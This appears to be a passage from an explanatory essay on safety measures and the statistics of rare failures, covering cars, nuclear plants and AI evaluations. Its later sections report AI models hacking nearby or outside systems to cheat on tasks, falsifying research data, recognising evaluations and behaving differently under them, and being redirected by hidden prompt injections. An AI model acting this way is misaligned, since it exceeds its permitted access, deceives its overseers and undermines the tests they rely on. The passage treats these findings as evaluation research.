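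Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, explain the hypothesis in economic terms. Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive sooner. A device that protects them at high speed makes driving fast less risky, so they may drive faster. Theory alone does not determine how much faster, so drivers could keep nearly all of the extra safety, keep none of it, or end up less safe than before.

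Winston and colleagues tested whether airbags and antilock brakes reduced collisions and injuries, using data on 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to choose cars with these devices, so a simple comparison would have overstated the devices' benefit. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They infer that drivers used the added safety to make faster trips.

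I would expect the same result from a device that worked but that the study was too small to assess.

The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. NHTSA's engineers had predicted that airbags would reduce injuries by about 20%. In a sample this small, that would be a difference of about three accidents, even if every car had gained an airbag. The researchers also had no data on driving speeds.

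Mazzae and colleagues measured the speeds of cars in Ohio with a laser speed gun and a video camera beside the road, then used number plates to find out which cars had antilock brakes. Average speeds were slightly higher with antilock brakes at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant at any of them, on wet roads or dry. The team concluded that drivers were not adapting their behaviour to the brakes in real traffic.

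That conclusion is broader than the measurement, because driving faster is only one way to use up a safety margin. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) recorded 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely than those without. They went no faster, perhaps because traffic was heavy. The Munich researchers also reported compensation in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which lists six mechanisms, including drivers paying less attention because they felt safer.

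Both of those studies observed taxi drivers, who spend all day in their cars and probably know their brakes well. Many ordinary American drivers did not know whether they had antilock brakes, and drivers can hardly compensate for a device they don't know they have. It therefore seems likely that some drivers compensated to some extent, but full compensation does not fit the 6–8% reduction in crashes. It also does not fit the long-term fall in deaths. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reports that vehicle occupant deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Safety equipment was only one of the causes, but deaths would not have fallen like this if drivers had always returned to their old level of risk.

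### Airbags

The Oslo researchers expected drivers to compensate less for airbags than for antilock brakes, because an airbag does nothing until a crash happens. The government's 1984 estimate for airbags was wrong for other reasons. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham, 2002) compared the figures behind that estimate with 1997 data and found three main errors. The analysts had overestimated how well airbags work and how many people would be killed or injured without them, and had underestimated how many people would wear seat belts.

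The first of these mistakes is about the airbag, and the other two are about the baseline. Such errors also compound. If an analyst multiplies three inputs that are each 45% too favourable, the estimated benefit is about three times the true one. Thompson and colleagues still judged airbags a reasonable investment, as did the Office of Management and Budget.

Winston and colleagues mention reports that the force of inflating airbags had killed more than 100 small adults and children in low-speed crashes, at a time when the press credited airbags with saving about 3,000 lives. Taken at face value, those figures mean that airbags saved about 30 people for each one they killed. But most of the people they killed would have survived without an airbag, since low-speed crashes are usually survivable. The design still needed to change, despite the favourable total, because it endangered children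 in the front seat. Kahane lists the changes that followed: switches for turning off the passenger airbag in some vehicles, a redesign in 1998–99, and later airbags that stay off or inflate less dangerously when a child is in the seat.

### What a test has to share with use

A test predicts performance in use only if it reproduces the conditions that affect how well the measure works. The track tests of antilock brakes used realistic surfaces, but the drivers were not representative of ordinary drivers. The brake lamp trials took place in ordinary traffic, but at a time when few cars had the lamp.

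Assigning lamps to cars at random would not have shown their long-term effect, because the drivers who need to react are in the cars behind, and they get used to the lamp as it spreads through traffic. Researchers would have had to put it on nearly every car in some towns and none in others, then wait several years. That would have been expensive and would have delayed a lamp that turned out to be worth having.

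A test also has to measure the right outcome. Antilock brakes shortened most stopping distances and kept cars stable, but neither result shows that fewer people died. The test subjects also need to resemble the people the measure will affect, including anyone it might hurt. An airbag test that used only adult-sized dummies could not reveal the danger to a small child.

The hypothetical AI filter's 90% score has the same weaknesses. It measures how many requests the filter blocked, not how many attacks it prevented. Testers may spend only two weeks trying to get past the filter, while real attackers can take months and share what works. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that brake engineers did not face.

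### Protections that caused accidents

The formula for a measure's value needs another term if the measure can itself cause an accident:

V = p × H × e − q × K − C

Here q is the annual probability that the measure causes an accident, and K is the harm that accident does. If the two kinds of accident are equally harmful, the measure reduces harm only when p × e is greater than q. For a very rare hazard, p × e is tiny, so even a small q can mean the measure does more harm than it prevents.

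The Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan is an example. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor, entering at the bottom of the vessel and flowing up through the core. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that late in the design, someone worried that if the core melted, the molten fuel would collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. Engineers added cone-shaped metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered them with a thin liner of zirconium, which has a high melting point. Touran (2022) dates the liner to 1959.

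Two of the liner's six pieces broke loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, reports that the liner blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted on 5 October 1966. There had been warnings in June, when sodium was leaving some assemblies 20–25% hotter than expected, and in August, when it was 40–47% hotter. Workers suspected faulty sensors and moved fuel around to check them. The liner had been added in case coolant flow was lost completely, which engineers later concluded was impossible. In that case p was zero, and the liner could only do harm. The designers did not know this in 1959, so it is fairer to criticise them for apparently not considering q.

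The steamship *Eastland* is a more disputed case. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, Congress approved a law requiring lifeboat seats for 75% of a ship's passengers. According to an EBSCO reference article, the general manager of a Great Lakes shipping company had warned Congress that extra boats on the upper decks could capsize some of the shallow vessels used there. The *Eastland* took on more boats and rafts before the law took effect, according to the writer Tara Ross. On 24 July 1915, it rolled over in the Chicago River while still tied to the wharf. The disaster killed 841 passengers and 3 crew, according to gCaptain's *Titanic Movie*.

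The lifeboats were not the only cause. The Shipyard Blog points out that the ship had been notoriously unstable since its launch in 1903, and questions whether it is fair to blame the lifeboats. *Eastland* (Hilton, 1995) attributes the disaster to earlier alterations together with the boats and rafts. On either account, lifeboats that made sense on an ocean liner were dangerous on this ship, because they added weight high up and the ship had little stability to spare. Congress had heard about this danger in advance, whereas the designers of Fermi 1 apparently had not heard about theirs.

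### Does adding safety add risk?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. A safety device is one more part, so it creates new interactions.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied this argument to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He later described three ways backup systems can backfire. A backup may share a weakness with the system it protects, or start an accident itself. People may neglect a task because they assume someone else is covering it. Managers who feel protected may run the system harder, which is risk compensation by an organisation.

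Shared weaknesses limit how much backups can help. Suppose two backups each fail once in 100 emergencies. If they fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000. But if a single cause also disables both once in 1,000 emergencies, they will fail together about once in 900. A third backup with the same weakness would improve that only to about once in 1,000, and would add another part that could break loose.

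One reply is that these are failures of design rather than of safety measures as such. Lochbaum argues that a reviewer who had asked what would happen if the liner came off could have prevented the Fermi accident. The Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016) also treats the accident as an example of haphazard engineering. This argument is persuasive for the liner, since loose metal in a coolant stream is easy to foresee. Perrow would answer that the question is obvious only now, and that reviewers of a complex plant have to think of thousands like it.

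Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where trained crews use many overlapping checks and have few serious accidents. Sagan objected that American nuclear weapons also had an excellent record, but the archives revealed a series of near misses behind it, so a good record may owe something to luck.

Cars provide some evidence that extra protection is not always self-defeating. Manufacturers have added safety devices for decades while deaths per mile have fallen. A later device can also make up for an earlier one's faults. Kahane and Dang estimate that antilock brakes alone increase fatal run-off-road crashes of cars by 9%, but that antilock brakes combined with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, reduce them by 30%. But cars are a favourable case, because a faulty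 airbag affects only the people in one vehicle and engineers can learn from thousands of crashes a year. The operators of Fermi 1 had one reactor, and they discovered the fault in its liner when the fuel melted.

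## Estimating the risk of failures that have never happened

Regulators who estimate benefits from past accidents calculate a benefit of zero for preventing an accident that has never happened. Nuclear engineers faced this problem early, because a meltdown could do enormous harm and very few had occurred. They broke the accident into smaller events, such as a power cut or a pump that does not start. These events happen often enough to count, and engineers can combine their probabilities to estimate the probability of the whole accident.

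Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, uses it to find the problems that could affect safety most, according to its background paper *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes adapting the same tools to AI.

### From a single fault to an accident

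A hypothetical chemical plant has a tank that bursts if the pressure gets too high. Two barriers protect it. Barrier A is an automatic shutdown system, which fails 10% of the time. Barrier B is an alarm that prompts an operator to stop the process by hand, and it fails 5% of the time.

An event tree begins with something going wrong and follows the consequences forwards. Here that is a slow rise in pressure, which happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. At each barrier, the tree splits into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. The tank bursts only if both barriers fail, so the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 bursts a year.

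A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. It could supply the 5% for barrier B, which fails if the alarm does not sound or the operator reacts too late. If these two causes have probabilities of 3% and 2%, the barrier fails about 5% of the time. Analysts add the probabilities, as an approximation, when any one cause is enough, and multiply them when several independent causes have to coincide. They continue down the tree until they reach parts with a known failure rate, such as a relay or a valve.

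The tank can also burst in two other ways. A runaway reaction raises the pressure too fast for an operator to respond, so only barrier A can prevent a burst. Corrosion can crack the tank at normal pressure, which neither barrier prevents.

| Path | Starts per year | Barriers that must fail | Bursts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow pressure rise | 0.1 | A and B | 0.0005 |
| 2. Runaway reaction | 0.002 | A | 0.0002 |
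| 3. Corrosion | 0.0001 | None | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | 0.0008 |

The total estimated rate is one burst in 1,250 years. The plant's owners can't wait long enough to verify that figure, but they can test whether the alarm fails about 3% of the time.

### The barrier to keep and the barrier to improve

The owners may also want to know which barrier is worth more. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) describes two ways to measure this. Risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if the barrier were lost. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk that would remain if the barrier never failed.

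Without barrier A, only the operator could stop a slow pressure rise, and every runaway reaction would burst the tank. The risk would be 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.002 + 0.0001 = 0.0071 bursts a year, about 8.9 times the present figure. If A never failed, only corrosion could burst the tank, and the risk would be an eighth of what it is now.

| | Bursts per year if lost | Risk achievement worth | Bursts per year if perfect | Risk reduction worth |
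|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier A | 0.0071 | 8.9 | 0.0001 | 8 |
| Barrier B | 0.0103 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 2.7 |

Barrier B is already more reliable than barrier A, so the plant would lose more without B but gain more from improving A. Which barrier is more valuable therefore depends on the decision. A manager deciding which barrier to inspect most often should start with B, while one with money for a single upgrade should look first at A. In an earlier report for the NRC, Vesely, Davis, Denning and Saltos recommended using reduction worth to choose improvements and achievement worth to decide what to keep reliable.

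Neither score includes cost. If a burst would do $1 billion of damage, a perfect barrier A would save $700,000 a year and a perfect barrier B $500,000. These savings are much closer together than the scores of 8 and 2.7, so B would be the better upgrade if it were $300,000 a year cheaper. American nuclear plants use importance scores to decide which equipment needs special treatment, such as stricter testing. But the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* cautions that different measures give different insights, and a panel of experts makes the final choice.

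### One cause that defeats both barriers

The figure for path 1 assumes that the two barriers share no weakness. Suppose instead that the automatic shutdown and the alarm rely on the same pressure sensor, which is stuck 1% of the time. Both barriers then fail in 1% of cases because of the sensor and in about another 0.5% by coincidence. This common-cause failure raises the total risk from 0.0008 to about 0.0018 bursts a year, although the sensor fails much less often than either barrier does for other reasons.

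It also changes what the owners should buy. Eliminating all of barrier A's other faults would now only reduce the risk to 0.0011, because a stuck sensor would still disable it. Giving each barrier its own sensor would reduce the risk to about 0.0010 and would probably cost much less.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes several failures of this kind at real plants. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor failed to open because the same latch mechanism had jammed in each. This happened twice, three days apart, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked from a water purifier and clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps.

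The worst case was at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer set cables on fire while using a candle to check for air leaks where they passed through a wall. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems because their cables ran through the same place, even though the systems were nominally separate. Operators kept the reactor cool with pumps meant for other purposes.

### What the Reactor Safety Study foresaw

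According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power was the *Reactor Safety Study*, completed in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two reactors in detail and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

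Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the study made nuclear power look safer than anyone could know it to be. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group's 1978 report recommended using event trees and fault trees more. But it concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, and that nobody could tell whether they were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

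Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that carried away its heat. The pressure rose and a relief valve opened to release it, but the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Misled by the water level, the operators thought the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The *Reactor Safety Study* had already covered much of this. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. It also considered relief valves that stick open. However, neither of the two reactors it analyzed came from Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the one at Three Mile Island. In that company's design, a loss of feedwater was more likely to open the relief valve, so the study's probabilities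 were too low for that design. The study also mainly considered operators who failed to do something necessary, and did not allow for a crew that misread the situation and turned down a working safety system.

The accident is also evidence against the overall figure. American power reactors had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years by then (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been only about 2%.

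### A forecast that proved accurate, according to other models

The *Reactor Safety Study* did better on station blackout, in which a plant loses its outside power and its emergency generators fail too. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and most of the pumps that remove the heat need electricity. The study indicated in 1975 that blackouts could be an important part of the total risk. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to cool its core through a blackout for a specified time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous* blames the industry's objections for a delay of more than a decade.

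The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, published in 2003, compares the forecast with what followed:

| | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage avoided, per million reactor-years | 26 | 32 |
| Plants that modified equipment | 39 | 72 |
| Radiation dose avoided, in person-rem | 145,000 | 178,000 |
| Cost | $61.5 million | $187 million |
| Person-rem avoided per $1 million | 2,400 | 954 |

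A person-rem is a unit of the dose received by a whole population. The benefit was about 1.2 times the forecast, so the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) included the rule among its 18 accurate benefit forecasts. The cost was three times the forecast, largely because many plants bought extra generators, which the NRC had not expected. Owners apparently thought the generators would partly pay for themselves, for instance by letting them take other equipment out of service for longer. OMB recorded no later cost estimate, so it classed the ratio of benefits to costs as accurate too. On the NRC's own figures, the forecast ratio was about 2.5 times the actual ratio, which was still within the range the agency had given.

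The benefit figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it isn't based on counts of actual accidents. Before the rule, the NRC estimated that blackouts would cause core damage 42 times per million reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident in about 240 years. The later estimate came from risk assessments by the plants' owners, so it mostly shows that two sets of models agreed.

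Some of the inputs were measurements, though. Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants surveyed had emergency generators that worked less than 95% of the time, compared with 3 of 102 afterwards. A later NRC study of all 103 operating plants again found a lower risk than earlier estimates, partly because the generators had improved. But the 2003 evaluation identified eight plants whose models may have underestimated how often the plants would lose outside power, by factors of 2 to 39. The rule almost certainly made blackouts less dangerous, but any estimate of how much less depends on the models.

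### Near misses

Near misses provide another check on a risk model. Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start, but the other works. Analysts can enter the two actual failures into the model as certainties and calculate the chance that the rest would have followed. If the second generator fails 5% of the time, and the crew would then have failed to restore power in time in 20% of cases, the chance of core damage was 1%. If there were 50 such events in 1,000 reactor-years, one would expect half an accident in that time, or one every 2,000 reactor-years, even if none had occurred.

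The Lewis group had recommended analysing real events in this way, and the NRC began doing so in the summer of 1979, after Three Mile Island. It calls the events accident sequence precursors. For its first report, it screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, kept more than 500 for closer review, and identified 169 precursors. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 0.0023 cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, or one case in about 435 reactor-years. That is 46 times the core melt rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*, although severe core damage and core melt are not quite the same. The estimate includes Three Mile Island, so it is not an independent prediction of that accident.

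For 1980 and 1981 the estimate fell to 0.00016. Precursors occurred about as often as before, but they were less serious, which Sattison attributes partly to more reliable systems and added protections.

The near miss most like Three Mile Island happened 18 months before it, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the plant was new and still building up to full power, and its reactor was nearly identical to Three Mile Island's. The reactor lost feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started almost exactly the same way. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse crew cut back the emergency cooling. But their reactor was at only 9% power, so it had much less heat to remove, and after about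 20 minutes they realised the valve was open and closed off the leak.

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage a core, and asked for new instructions to operators. The company had still not sent the instructions to its customers when a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down 13 months later.

A scoring system might not have helped. The NRC calls a precursor significant if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in 1,000, a threshold that Davis-Besse only just meets. Of the 36 significant precursors that the NRC now lists from before Three Mile Island, 29 have higher scores. The chance of core damage was 0.4 for the Browns Ferry fire and 0.3 for an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. Davis-Besse's low score may be fair for a reactor at 9% power with a crew that found the leak, but it doesn't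 reflect Dunn's observation that operators at every similar plant had learned to respond to a misleading water level in the same way.

Near-miss analysis also depends on plants reporting their near misses. American law requires nuclear plants to do so, and the NRC keeps inspectors on site, so Sattison considers compliance almost complete. Even so, long-term trends are hard to interpret because the NRC has changed its models and its criteria for selecting events several times.

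NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period. The count is a poor measure of the danger, because two of the precursors account for about 65% of the total risk. A low count can also hide a problem in one type of equipment. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, which equals the record.

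### The accident nobody thought of

The main objection to probabilistic risk assessment is that a model includes only the accidents that someone thought of. Few analysts before 1975 would have included a fire started by a candle, which happened that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. At the Hatch plant in Georgia in 1985, water from a fire-protection system in the ventilation fell onto a control panel, causing a relief valve to stick open and disabling an emergency cooling system. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and a tsunami then flooded the emergency generators. The blackout lasted for days, whereas American plants had prepared for four or eight hours. Analysts can't list the accidents they have overlooked, so they don't know how much risk to add to the total.

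Defenders of the method reply that it can still rank known weaknesses. The tank example partly supports them. Suppose the owners have overlooked a fourth path, which bypasses both barriers and bursts the tank 0.001 times a year. The true risk is then 0.0018, more than double their estimate. But a perfect barrier A would still prevent 0.0007 bursts a year and a perfect barrier B 0.0005, so the owners would be right about which to improve and how much to pay for it.

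Rankings can also help identify cheap improvements. At the Monticello plant in Minnesota, a procedure for switching off less important equipment to save the batteries during a blackout cut the estimated risk of core damage by 17%. An additional diesel generator at Diablo Canyon in California cut that plant's estimate by 14–18%. The NRC evaluation of the blackout rule also found a problem with older guidance that plants should shut down if a power source was out of service for too long. Shutting down can put more strain on the grid and make a blackout more likely.

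The defence fails if the overlooked path depends on one of the barriers. Suppose instead that the fourth path starts 0.01 times a year and only the operator can stop it. It then adds 0.0005 bursts a year. A perfect barrier B would now prevent 0.0010 bursts a year, compared with 0.0007 for a perfect A, so the owners would be upgrading the wrong barrier.

Such a mistake is less likely when more experience has gone into the model. The NRC reports that precursors from the latest ten years revealed no new ways for components to fail, so the models of American reactors probably have few gaps of that kind left. By then, the NRC had collected more than half a century of incident reports, which the designers of a new technology do not have.

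## What tests without a failure can show

Designers can test a new technology before release. If it works well, most tests will end without a serious failure. The value of those results depends on how many tests there were and how closely they resembled real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI model misbehaves with probability p each time someone uses it, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

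(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce 300 failures a day.

If the failure rate were above 0.03%, 10,000 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but even a small rate matters when a model is heavily used. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour too rare to appear during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

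### Comparing two safeguards

A company choosing between two safeguards needs to see both of them fail, often enough to rule out luck. If their failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of tests it needs for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If one safeguard fails once in 100,000 uses and the other half as often, n is 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005², or about 4.7 million tests of each. The worse one would fail about 47 times and the better one about 24 times. Detecting a halving takes about that many failures however rare they are, so the number of tests grows as the failures get rarer:

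| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to show the rate is no higher | Tests of each safeguard needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 470 million |

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September, has an example of each calculation. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and replayed the last step of each with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. At those rates the formula gives about 30,000 tasks per model, so the comparison was large enough. Neither model was flagged at the highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader harmful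 plan. The rule of three only puts each model's rate of such flags below about 1 in 18,000.

### Software that must almost never fail

A common target for aircraft systems whose failure could cause a crash is at most one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot confirm such a low failure rate. The rule of three would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take a thousand computers running day and night about 340 years.

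Having separate teams write several versions of a program does not avoid the need for infeasible amounts of testing. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating this would also take an infeasible amount of testing. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, which is another common-cause failure.

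Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, after seeing it run for T hours without failing, should give it a T/(T + t) chance of surviving another t hours. When t equals T, the chance is one half, so a year without a failure justifies only even odds on a second year. Other evidence, such as the record of similar programs or the quality of the design, can raise those odds. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could make up a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability shown by testing and the reliability required.

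### What 271 million driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, analysts would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

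The driverless taxi company Waymo had almost reached the first figure by June 2026. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
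|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the ordinary streets of these cities. Three crashes is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky and the long-run average is closer to nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. Waymo could show this without driving billions of miles because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference is so large.

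The record doesn't yet support the same claim about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. At the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national average. One death would raise the bound to about 1.7. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets, and Waymo advises against using it.

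Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths, since it is hard to see how they could avoid 95% of serious crashes and still have as many fatal ones. But this is an inference from serious crashes to deaths, and the third brake lamp prevented injuries without any detectable effect on deaths.

The record also does not cover every kind of driving. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and these cities get no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo could beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. Some kinds of crash are still too few to show a clear difference. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. Miles driven with old software are evidence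 about a new release only if the new release is at least as good. Waymo uses a separate review, not its crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

### When the tests do not resemble use

Developers can test AI models much faster than cars because they can run many copies at once, so a test of 300,000 prompts is realistic. Making those prompts resemble what users will do is harder, and the rule of three assumes that every test is a random draw from real use. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and varies each one 100 times, the 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 3% instead of 0.03%.

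A model that shows no failures in one test may still fail a similar one. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted extremely difficult hacking exercises in which it could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was not part of the task. It never did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI cautions that seeing no attacks in its own test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

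Some AI models also recognise when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. Apollo Research, an outside group, gave GPT-6 Astra a research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It did so in none of 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the second rate is below 0.015%. But in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, and this rose to 50.6% when Astra was set to reason for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

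Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 5,000 of 10,000 clean tests are then informative, and the upper bound doubles to 0.06%. The loss is probably more serious than a doubled bound, because the recognised tests are unlikely to be a random half. Scenarios with an obvious opportunity to misbehave are the most useful tests and also the easiest to recognise. If the model recognises all of them, clean results, however many, are no evidence of how it would act on a real opportunity.

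Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, though. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when every task where either model mentioned being tested was left out. This suggests that Astra did not do better merely because it noticed the test more often, although a model may recognise a test without saying so. Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

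Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the models OpenAI released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, but it showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is therefore losing ground, and that it is safe to assume future Astra models will always recognise tests unless the company changes course. The evidence does not establish that they always will, but a similar score is weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognises more of the tests.

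### Getting more from a limited number of tests

Testers can search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure instead of sampling ordinary use. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra, using instructions hidden in material such as web pages to redirect the model. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A search like this finds weaknesses that random testing would miss, but it does not measure how often they will cause harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that it can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others if testers look in the wrong place.

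Another approach is to spend more of the testing effort on answers that seem to be going wrong. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a model partway through many answers and uses its internal activity to judge which are most likely to end in the failure. The method then samples more continuations of those answers, and gives each continuation a smaller weight so that the final estimate is not inflated. This helps because it breaks a rare event into likelier steps. If a failure requires three steps, each with a 1% chance once the previous one has happened, its overall probability is one in a million, but a few thousand samples at each step are enough to estimate it.

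Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, extrapolate from the probabilities of failures that have not happened yet. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely a question is to produce a particular harmful sentence even if the model refuses every time they ask. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows. For example, if the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the sentence and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 60.

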